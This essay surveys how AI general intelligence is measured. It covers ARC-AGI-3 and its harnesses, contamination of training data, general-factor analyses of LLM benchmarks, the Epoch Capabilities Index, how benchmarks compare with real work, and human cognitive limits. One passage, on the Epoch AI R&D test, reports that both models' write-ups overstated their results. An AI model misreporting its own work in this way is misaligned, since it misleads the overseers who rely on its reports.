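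The foundation had good reasons to distrust harnesses. In its early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left its score on another game at 0%. The harness seems to have contained strategies that suited only some games. If so, part of the skill came from the harness's designers. The foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding".

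In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness with more general advice. It makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. They report scores of about 99% on the public games with two Claude models. The advice would help with many games, but the models didn't come up with this way of learning themselves.

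In a reply to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them. OpenAI's two settings meet this condition, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of test.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning retained and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort under the standard harness. The harness clearly matters a great deal, but the article's title overstates its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help and scored only 38.3% on easier games, so the model must account for much of Astra's success.

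Counting this kind of memory as part of the system is reasonable, because the harness gives Astra no information about the games and only preserves what Astra has already worked out. A person who forgot every thought after each move would learn slowly too, and we include people's memory when we judge their intelligence. The standard test is still useful because it measures how well a model chooses what to write down, which matters whenever its memory is limited.

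### Fewer actions than people

When its reasoning was retained, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, because even a system that could finish a game might need far more exploration.

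The comparison has some weaknesses. The human testers earned a $5 bonus for each game they finished and nothing for using fewer actions, so they had reason to press keys freely and see what happened. Astra could also reason for any length of time between moves, because only actions count. Its runs cost more than $300 per game, while the testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus any bonus.

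The foundation chose the number of actions as a proxy for every resource a learner uses, including time and computing. People are still far more efficient on cost alone. But actions are a reasonable measure of experience in Chollet's formula, and Astra did better than the typical tester on that measure.

### Practice on similar games

Counting actions does not measure priors, so Astra might be like Ana, or like Ben, who learned quickly because he had played similar games before. General knowledge from a model's training makes little difference, since priors count only as far as they help with the task. Practice on thousands of similar games would help someone get past the patrols in tu93, but knowing French would not.

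There is good evidence that models have been trained on the older puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt represented colours as digits but included no key. The model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. A developer could also use a model to create and solve millions of new puzzles, check the answers, and train it on the reasoning that succeeded. The foundation believes something like this has happened with both grid tests, whether or not developers intended it.

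A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of fast learning. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. The network began with almost no knowledge, so under Chollet's formula its 44% may reflect more efficient learning than a higher score from a model that had seen millions of puzzles. But the network can only solve grid puzzles, and its average over all human tasks would be close to zero, so efficient learning in one area doesn't make a system general either.

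ARC-AGI-3 was designed to prevent this kind of preparation. Its private games were made different from the public ones, and the games were also checked against each other. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs joined together. These precautions don't stop a company from building its own games in the same format, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did.

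*ARC-AGI-3* argued that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge from training and can get exact feedback, while human reasoning has no such limit. If that is still true, Astra has probably practised on many similar games. If it hasn't, its success is evidence against the argument. The argument may also overstate how general human reasoning is, since people reason much better about subjects they know.

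Even if Astra had practised heavily, it still had to discover the rules of each private game. Practice might have taught it useful habits, such as trying every key once at the start, but people who play video games have such habits too. OpenAI also cites some evidence from outside the benchmark, a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game that came out after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, so some of its rules would have been familiar.

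The results are good evidence that Astra learns new games of this type quickly. They are weaker evidence that it would learn an unfamiliar trade or science as quickly, because success on 55 games in one format doesn't show how its learning varies across other tasks.

### Whether Astra's notes show understanding

As it plays, Astra keeps notes in its own shorthand. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Other notes list, in order, planned changes to a mechanism. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

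Some researchers think understanding consists of this kind of compactness. Case and Danger defend a version of this idea in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. In the puzzle with the green rings, a solver could memorise which cells turned yellow, but the rule "fill what green encloses" is shorter and also works on new grids. Mitchell and Krakauer similarly compare understanding to a compact scientific theory.

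Case and Danger built a program that searches for short rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It uses no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Few people would say it understands much, so finding short rules for one kind of data is not enough for understanding in any broad sense.

Notes show understanding only if they help the player predict what will happen. A position written in shorthand is just a record, but some of Astra's work does help with prediction. When a research harness allowed it to run programs, Astra wrote one to find its way through the maze in tu93. It then added rules for fighting guards, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what it saw. Earlier models often failed at this step because they kept a mistaken idea of how the whole game worked.

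On the functional view, which judges understanding by what a system can do, Astra understood the game because it found the rules, used them to plan, and applied them on later levels that combined them in new ways. The evidence would be stronger if Astra could also spot a broken rule, design a new level, or play a version with the same rules but different graphics. Mitchell's group found that models often failed when they had to use the rule of a grid puzzle in several ways, and nobody seems to have tried the same test with these games.

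### A new test after each success

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test what the organisers call the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas.

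The ARC Prize Foundation says its tests are meant to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, so it needs a new one whenever machines close the old gap. Critics could call this moving the goalposts. The foundation's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a test on which a model scores 100% can't measure further progress. Chollet's definition of intelligence has also stayed the same since 2019, and the foundation announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It admitted that its prediction about efficiency had failed. The criticism would be fair if the foundation treated every failure as proof that machines lack intelligence and every success as irrelevant, but it calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

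The method is biased because the foundation looks for tasks that people can do and machines can't yet, and leaves out tasks that machines learn easily and people find impossible. Machines will therefore do badly on each new test at first, however capable they have become at everything else. The tests can show that a gap exists, but not how large it is compared with everything a mind might learn.

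ARC-AGI-4 may also stop comparing machines with ordinary people. The foundation kept an ARC-AGI-3 game only if ordinary people could finish it. If only exceptional people can do the ARC-AGI-4 tasks, a machine could fail them and still match nearly everyone, so its failure would be a poor reason to deny that it had general intelligence.

Testing for invention will be difficult because models have already produced new ideas. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, needed a construction that a leading specialist had never seen. Faisal reports that the organisers see the year's mathematical proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, as AI working through problems that people had already stated precisely. If such results don't count as invention, a test would have to involve something more, such as deciding which problem is worth solving.

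### Deriving general relativity

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of this more demanding kind. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915.

Much of the material was available by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and two years later he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The system would have to supply the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, along with equations for how matter produces it.

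Testers could easily check the result, because the right equations account for Mercury's orbit and predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds. In 1911 Einstein published a figure of about half that, so a system that relied on the existing literature would get the wrong answer.

A cut-off date limits a system's priors more strictly than ARC-AGI-3 does, because nobody in 1911 could write practice problems about a theory that didn't exist yet. But the test doesn't measure efficiency, because a system could pass after trying a million theories, as long as it could recognise the right one.

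Success would be strong evidence of invention in physics, though it wouldn't show that the system could learn to drive or run a shop. Failure would mean much less, because almost everyone alive in 1911 would have failed too. Chen and colleagues would place such a discovery in their superhuman tier. The system might also fail because far less text survives from before 1912 than modern models train on.

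The testers would have to avoid giving the system hints. Misdated documents, later editions and the question itself could all reveal parts of the theory. Asking for a theory in which gravity curves space would give away the central idea, and even asking for a better theory of gravity would hint at where to look. Developers who know the answer might also keep adjusting the system until it succeeded. Repeating the test with other discoveries and cut-off dates, without further adjustments, would show whether the first success depended on such help.

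## Whether many scores reflect one ability, and what they predict

A model that learns new games quickly might still be slow to learn a trade. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny that minds fit on a single scale, would expect such gaps. But if models that did well on one test nearly always did well on the others, a single number could describe each model with little loss of information. Psychologists have argued for over a century about what such a pattern means in people.

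### How one factor can summarise many tests

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic, puzzles and memory tests. A correlation measures how strong such a tendency is. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Here are some invented correlations between four tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
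|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce a table like this. Here one factor is enough. A test's correlation with the factor is called its loading. The loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. Multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

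Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. In this example, the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores, 25% in memory scores and 43.5% on average across the four tests. A general factor is one on which every test has a substantial loading.

Real human scores look similar. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. Researchers have also reported general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer.

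### One ability or thousands

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and concluded that all mental tests draw on one general ability. Dhar and colleagues trace the modern debate about general intelligence to Spearman's dispute with Godfrey Thomson, who showed that the same pattern could arise without a general ability. Thomson supposed that the mind has a huge number of small, independent abilities, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because they use some of the same abilities.

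Suppose there are 10,000 equally important small abilities. Vocabulary uses 6,400 of them, arithmetic 4,900, puzzles 3,600 and memory 2,500. Since vocabulary uses 64% of all the abilities, it should use about 64% of the 4,900 that arithmetic uses, or 3,136. If a person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the abilities it uses, then:

correlation = shared abilities ÷ √(abilities in first test × abilities in second test)

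For vocabulary and arithmetic, the correlation is 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. The other five correlations also match the table exactly, so the table can't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

On Spearman's account, raising general ability would raise every score, while on Thomson's, each of the small abilities would have to improve separately. They also differ about unfamiliar tasks. On Thomson's account, high scores still predict success on a new task that draws on the same 10,000 abilities, but not on one that needs abilities none of the tests used.

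Thomson's account doesn't rule out general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense, because someone strong in most of the 10,000 abilities would have both breadth and depth.

### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in LLMs. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed those that were too similar to others, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, a stronger pattern than in people. A set of questions on algebra and statistics had the highest loading on this factor, 0.96.

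The 12 tests were not very varied. Nine came from a single exam, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them almost the same test. Some tests also had thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance and so raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac considered only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than the average in people. None of the tests covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

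Other studies have found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same percentage for eight tests in Danish. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) instead found three factors among 29 models, one each for comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. But the comprehension factor correlated with the other two, as one would expect if the three had something in common.

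A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how capable any of them is. The 591 models answered fewer than half the questions correctly on average, yet the factor was very strong. The factor therefore adds little to the case that current models have general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac call it "artificial general ability", partly because the models may have acquired a lot of knowledge and skill without being good at solving new problems.

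### Why scores might rise together

Among children aged 4 to 14, height, vocabulary and arithmetic skill all correlate strongly because they increase with age, even though being taller doesn't improve a child's vocabulary or arithmetic.

Model size could have a similar effect. Suppose two small models score 20% and 30% on coding, and 30% and 20% on history. Two large ones score 70% and 80% on coding, and 80% and 70% on history. Among models of the same size, the better coder is worse at history, but across all four models the correlation is 0.92. In Ilić and Gignac's study, larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54.

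Release dates matter too, because newer models are usually trained with more computing power and better data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch warns that including models from many years raises these figures, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

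Shared training data could have the same effect. If one developer collects more and better text than another, its model may do better at law, medicine and history because it has read more about each of them. Test format could also matter, because a model that handles multiple-choice questions badly will lose marks in every subject tested that way.

Developers may also improve many abilities at once because their customers want all of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, every ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, as they would under Spearman's and Thomson's accounts.

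In Epoch's data, one dimension captured about half the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much smaller one separated models good at using computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The models at the computer-use end were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this work apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics, which suggests that abilities rise together partly because developers choose to work on all of them. However, the second dimension was only borderline significant.

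Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't trained on, to see whether the scores still follow the general pattern, though outsiders can rarely be sure what counts as unusual.

### Separating size from ability

Ryan Kearns tried to remove the effect of size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis. The data were the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, judging logical arguments and keeping track of objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor model treats each score as:

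score = (loading 1 × ability 1) + (loading 2 × ability 2) + … + error

With this model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then made two changes. The first was to let size influence each ability:

ability = (effect of size × logarithm of the number of parameters) + remainder

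The second was to rescale the scores to allow for guessing and for the way that scores level off near 100%:

rescaled score = log[(score − score from guessing) ÷ (1 − score)]

On a task with two options, for example, rising from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as rising from 70% to 75%.

After both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first mattered most for simple counting and reading formulas, the second for sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third for keeping track of things over many steps. Kearns concluded that the apparent single dominant factor had been a stand-in for model size.

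The thesis's own results undermine this conclusion. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the rescaling, and including size made almost no difference. Finding three factors also doesn't rule out a general ability, because psychologists find several narrower factors in human scores too, and these correlate with one another.

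Kearns also subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted, then correlated the remainders. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but what remains is about as strong as the correlation between human test scores. Some of it may come from training data or release dates, which this calculation left out.

Even the part of the correlation that model size explains could reflect a real ability. A car with a bigger engine usually has more power, so it climbs hills and accelerates faster. Controlling for engine size would weaken the correlation between climbing speed and acceleration, even though power causes both. Size might likewise improve a model's scores by giving it more of some general ability.

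Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, by fitting the predictions to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and checking them against the highest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| An existing method that also uses other scores | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. But both methods beat size alone on all 19 tasks. A model's scores on some puzzles therefore help predict its scores on others, whatever makes them rise together.

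### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures much of what benchmarks measure, combining their scores makes sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. A simple average would be misleading, because different models are run on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale.

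The index borrows a formula from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who have taken different exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch's software gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores together. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Scores from models tested on two benchmarks show which is harder, so it is possible to compare models tested on only one or the other.

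*The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. The formula shows what this five-point difference means on particular tests. Epoch AI puts the difficulty of both ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) at 145.4. The third benchmark in the table is invented.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 |
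|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 87% | 91% |
| Invented harder test | 170 | 0.08 | 48% | 58% |

Five points make almost no difference on a test that both models find easy, but a considerable difference on one that suits their level.

A score of 174 is a position on a scale that Epoch fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, not a percentage or an IQ. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the two newer models would have scored 74 and 69 rather than 174 and 169, so it makes no sense to say that one is 3% more capable than the other. The scores also don't show how the models compare with people, because Epoch calculates the index only from models' results.

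Equal steps on the scale may not be equal improvements either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the people who built the scale. A rise from 164 to 169 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 169 to 174.

The formula also gives each model a single capability score, so it would produce a ranking even if a model's abilities were unrelated. In that case the index would predict individual scores badly, but Epoch finds that it predicts them well. A single number can still hide differences that matter to, for example, a company choosing a programming model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an earlier version of the index in which Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led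 167 to 164.

### From benchmark scores to real work

Mitchell has argued that success on benchmarks rarely predicts performance in the real world. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models with higher puzzle scores didn't always have higher ratings. This offers some support for Mitchell's claim, but votes don't measure real work, since a voter may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

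Epoch made a more direct comparison by giving models work that its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they would apply to a person. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria might need a few corrections or might have to be redone from scratch, so this average doesn't mean the models completed 65% of the tasks.

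*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that then led the index. None met the standard for an Epoch employee.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can make models look more useful than they are. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty relative to earlier models rather than to people. They prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the test. Real work adds other demands, such as finding out what the task requires.

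Research is even harder to capture in a benchmark. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they had already been exposed to it.

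This is a very demanding test, because most human researchers would also fail to match a recent advance on request. The models' failure shows they couldn't replace that method's inventors, but it doesn't show they would be useless as assistants.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of research work at the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

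The gap between 79% and 25% is compatible with a single general ability, because one kind of task may be harder. In Epoch's formula with a slope of 0.08, a difference of about 30 points in difficulty would produce both figures. But nobody could have predicted the two success rates from a model's index score without first knowing how hard each kind of task was for models.

These rates also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers keep back work they expect agents to do badly, the rates will be higher than they would be for all research tasks. But an agent that needs help once may still save a lot of time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That suggests they find the agents valuable, though OpenAI's staff are using their own company's product.

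Mitchell's claim is right about how well a model will do a particular job. The models at the top of the index still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, and one company's agents did very well at one kind of research task and badly at another. Her claim is too strong if it means that benchmarks can't help identify the better models. The two models that did best on Epoch's real tasks in October were also the top two in the version of the index that Lee describes.

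OpenAI's agents likewise completed more work as benchmark scores rose during 2026. This is weaker evidence, because both could simply have risen with time. A better check would compare many models of the same age on the same real work. Epoch's November test covered only six models, too few to show how closely index scores match performance on real work.

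## Whether human cognitive limits are part of general intelligence

Melanie Mitchell suspects that some human weaknesses help to make people generally intelligent, and that a machine without them could not be generally intelligent. Most tests of intelligence reward speed, memory and accuracy. By that standard, a machine that remembers everything and never sleeps has an advantage over a person, and it would be foolish to give it human weaknesses.

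### Flaws that may be inseparable from intelligence

In the 2019 newspaper essay *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell criticises writers who imagine a machine with a person's flexibility and a computer's speed and precision, but without slow thinking, emotions, irrational biases or the need for sleep. She doubts that these qualities can go together, because she sees human intelligence as a tightly connected system whose parts can't easily be separated. She thinks it evolved largely to help people live in groups, and that emotions and biases may be what make us "generally intelligent social beings rather than narrow savants". For example, loyalty to friends is a bias, but someone without it would struggle to keep friends. Mitchell says she can't prove her view, and the essay cites no experiments to support it.

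Mitchell cites *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons carry out elaborate calculations all the time, but we can't load our grocery bill into them and read off the total. Hofstadter distinguished the neurons from the "symbol level", where our conscious thinking happens, and thought we would be "addle-brained" if we had access to the neurons. A thinking program might likewise run on circuits that add quickly but be unable to use them for its own sums. Mitchell thinks our lack of access to our neurons is useful because it lets us think about what matters for survival without being overwhelmed by the workings of our own brains.

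The idea that limits are part of intelligence could mean any of three things:

- Human limits explain why human intelligence takes the form it does.
- Limits like these help any learner, human or machine.
- Nothing can be generally intelligent without them.

Mitchell believes something close to the last and strongest claim. Evidence for the weaker claims wouldn't establish it. For instance, short lives may explain why people learn quickly, even if a machine that never wore out could learn just as quickly.

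### How limits shaped human thinking

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths has worked out in detail how limits could have shaped human intelligence. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he starts from three limits and asks what kind of mind would cope well with them.

| Human limit | How people cope | Why a machine may not have to |
|---|---|---|
| Time: a life lasts well under a million hours | They learn from a few examples | Developers can give it many lifetimes of data |
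| Computation: each person has one brain of fixed capacity | They break problems into parts | Developers can add more processors |
| Communication: nobody can copy the contents of a brain | They use language, teaching and writing | One machine can copy what another has learned |

People had to learn to recognise tigers from a few examples because they would not have lived long enough to see thousands. Learning from so few examples requires an inductive bias that favours the right conclusions. Evolution gave people some of these biases, much as it gave newborn gazelles the ability to run. Machines can learn with a weaker inductive bias because they can be given more data. GPT-3 was trained on over 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths estimates that a person would need more than 5,000 years to speak that many words without a pause.

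People set themselves subgoals because their computation is limited, which Griffiths illustrates with the Rubik's cube. The shortest solution from any position takes at most 20 moves, but these solutions have little pattern, and Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so a table with one byte for each would fill 43 million terabytes. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They memorise up to a few hundred short sequences and aim for subgoals, such as completing one side. Their method takes longer to carry out, but its instructions fit in a short booklet.

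Griffiths concludes that subgoals result from limited computation and are not a necessary part of intelligence. With enough computation, a machine could plan all the way to the end. This may be why some moves by Go programs seem alien to experts, who can't identify any goal behind them.

But few machines can do that much computation. Programs that solve the cube don't store the whole table either. One common method first brings the cube into a smaller family of positions, which amounts to a subgoal, and then solves it from there. Language models also work through problems in steps. They may have learned this from human writing, but it also helps them because they can do only a limited amount of computation per token.

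Other animals also have short lives, small brains and no way to copy their memories, as Griffiths points out, but they don't have science or written language. So these limits alone can't have produced human intelligence. They may explain the form it took once other causes, such as the evolution of a large brain, had made it possible.

Griffiths expects a machine to need humanlike abilities when it faces humanlike limits. A space probe, for example, has little power and can't wait for instructions from Earth, so it would have to learn quickly and decide for itself. A system without these limits might lack traits associated with human intelligence, but he says it would still have a "different flavor of intelligence". His account supports the claim that limits shaped human intelligence, but counts against Mitchell's view that general intelligence requires them.

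### Biases that save effort

Griffiths describes a paradox about human thinking. Psychologists find that people make systematic errors, while computer scientists admire how many different problems people can solve with so little computation. Both observations make sense if people use shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this into a method for studying the mind. They judge a way of thinking by its costs as well as its results:

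value of a method = expected benefit of the result − cost of the time and effort it takes

In one of their examples, a person who wants to win at least $5 has seven gambles to choose from. The person takes the second gamble because all its possible prizes are above $5, and never looks at the other five. Economists call this satisficing, or accepting the first option that is good enough. It can look lazy, since one of the remaining gambles may well be better.

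Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10, and examining one takes $1.25 worth of effort. Someone who already has an option worth $5 has a 50% chance that the next one will be better, and if it is, it will be worth $2.50 more on average. The expected gain from examining it is therefore $1.25, the same as the value of the effort, so it makes sense to stop at anything above $5.

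| Method | Average value of the choice | Average cost of looking | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine all seven and take the best | $8.75 | $8.75 | $0 |
| Take the first worth more than $5 | $7.48 | $2.48 | $5.00 |

Satisficing is much better for this person, but a computer that could examine the options at almost no cost should look at all seven and keep nearly the whole $8.75. The bias is useful only because thinking uses limited resources. Resource-rational analysis therefore suggests that a mind with more resources should have fewer biases of this kind, the opposite of what we would expect if these biases were inseparable from intelligence.

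The same approach may explain why people dwell on the best and worst possible outcomes. This can make them afraid of flying or too eager to buy lottery tickets, but it may be a sensible use of limited attention if extreme outcomes usually matter most.

Supporters of a theory like this could excuse almost any mistake if they were free to invent a suitable mental limit. Lieder and Griffiths accept that it is too early to say how well people use their mental resources. In some experiments where people judge which way dots are moving, they gather more evidence than they should before deciding, so they don't always find the best compromise between speed and accuracy, even allowing for how fast they can think.

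### When less information gives better answers

Satisficing saves effort but leads to a slightly worse choice. *More Is Not Always Better* (Hertwig and Todd, 2003) argues that using less information can sometimes improve the choice.

Hertwig and Todd asked Americans and Germans which of the 50 highest-ranked American liberal arts colleges they had heard of. The Americans recognised 75% of the names and the Germans 22%. They then calculated how often each group would pick the higher-ranked of two colleges by choosing a name it recognised over one it didn't. The Germans would have been right 58% of the time and the Americans 54%. Good colleges tend to be better known abroad, so if a German hasn't heard of a college, that is evidence that it ranks lower.

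The comparison is unfair to the Americans, because the figures appear to be calculated as if people guess whenever they recognise both names, and most Americans would know something else about the colleges. An experiment by Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer is more convincing because its results come from students' answers. Students at the University of Chicago were asked which of two cities was larger. Their median score was 71% for American cities and 73% for German ones, although they knew far more about the American cities.

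A third study compared four ways of deciding which of two things ranks higher on some measure, using 20 datasets on subjects ranging from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. Take the Best checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides using the first one that differs between the two options, ignoring the rest. Minimalist does the same but checks the clues in random order. Dawes's rule counts the clues for and against each option, and multiple regression calculates a weight for each clue.

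| Method | Correct on new data | Correct on the data used to set it up | Clues used on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | 73% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

Regression did best on the original data but worse than Take the Best on new data. It had overfitted, treating accidents in the original data as general patterns. Hertwig and Todd compare this to predicting a presidential election in every state from Florida's result in 2000, when badly designed ballots affected the vote. A method that uses less information has fewer chances to learn such accidents. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, conclude that a biased mind can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that uses more information.

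These results are good evidence that ignoring information can help, but a learner doesn't need a small memory to ignore things, since a computer can run Take the Best too. Statisticians can also reduce overfitting while still using every clue, for example by giving all of them smaller weights. A learner needs the right inductive bias, and a limited mind is only one way to get it.

A small working memory may also help people notice that two things go together. The psychologist Yaakov Kareev pointed out that when two things are correlated, a small sample tends to make the correlation look stronger than it is. People can hold only about seven items in mind, so they are likely to see an exaggerated version of the pattern and notice it sooner. In an experiment by Kareev and colleagues, people with smaller working memories did detect correlations faster. But small samples also produce more false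 alarms. That risk is worth taking if missing a pattern could be fatal, as it might be with signs of a predator, but not if a false alarm would do serious harm.

Hertwig and Todd suggest that human brains may have stayed limited because simple rules worked so well that there was little selection for larger brains, which use a lot of energy and make birth more difficult. This reverses the usual assumption that we rely on simple rules because our brains are limited. Hills and Hertwig similarly argue that improvements to the mind come with trade-offs, which would explain why we haven't already evolved to be smarter. Some of these trade-offs may apply to any mind, but the difficulty of giving birth to babies with larger brains doesn't apply to computers.

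### Learning language with a small memory

The best-known evidence that limits help learning is *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993). Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language resembling English. In a sentence such as "the boys who the girl chases see the dog", the network had to remember the plural "boys" to predict "see" and not "sees", despite the singular "girl" in between.

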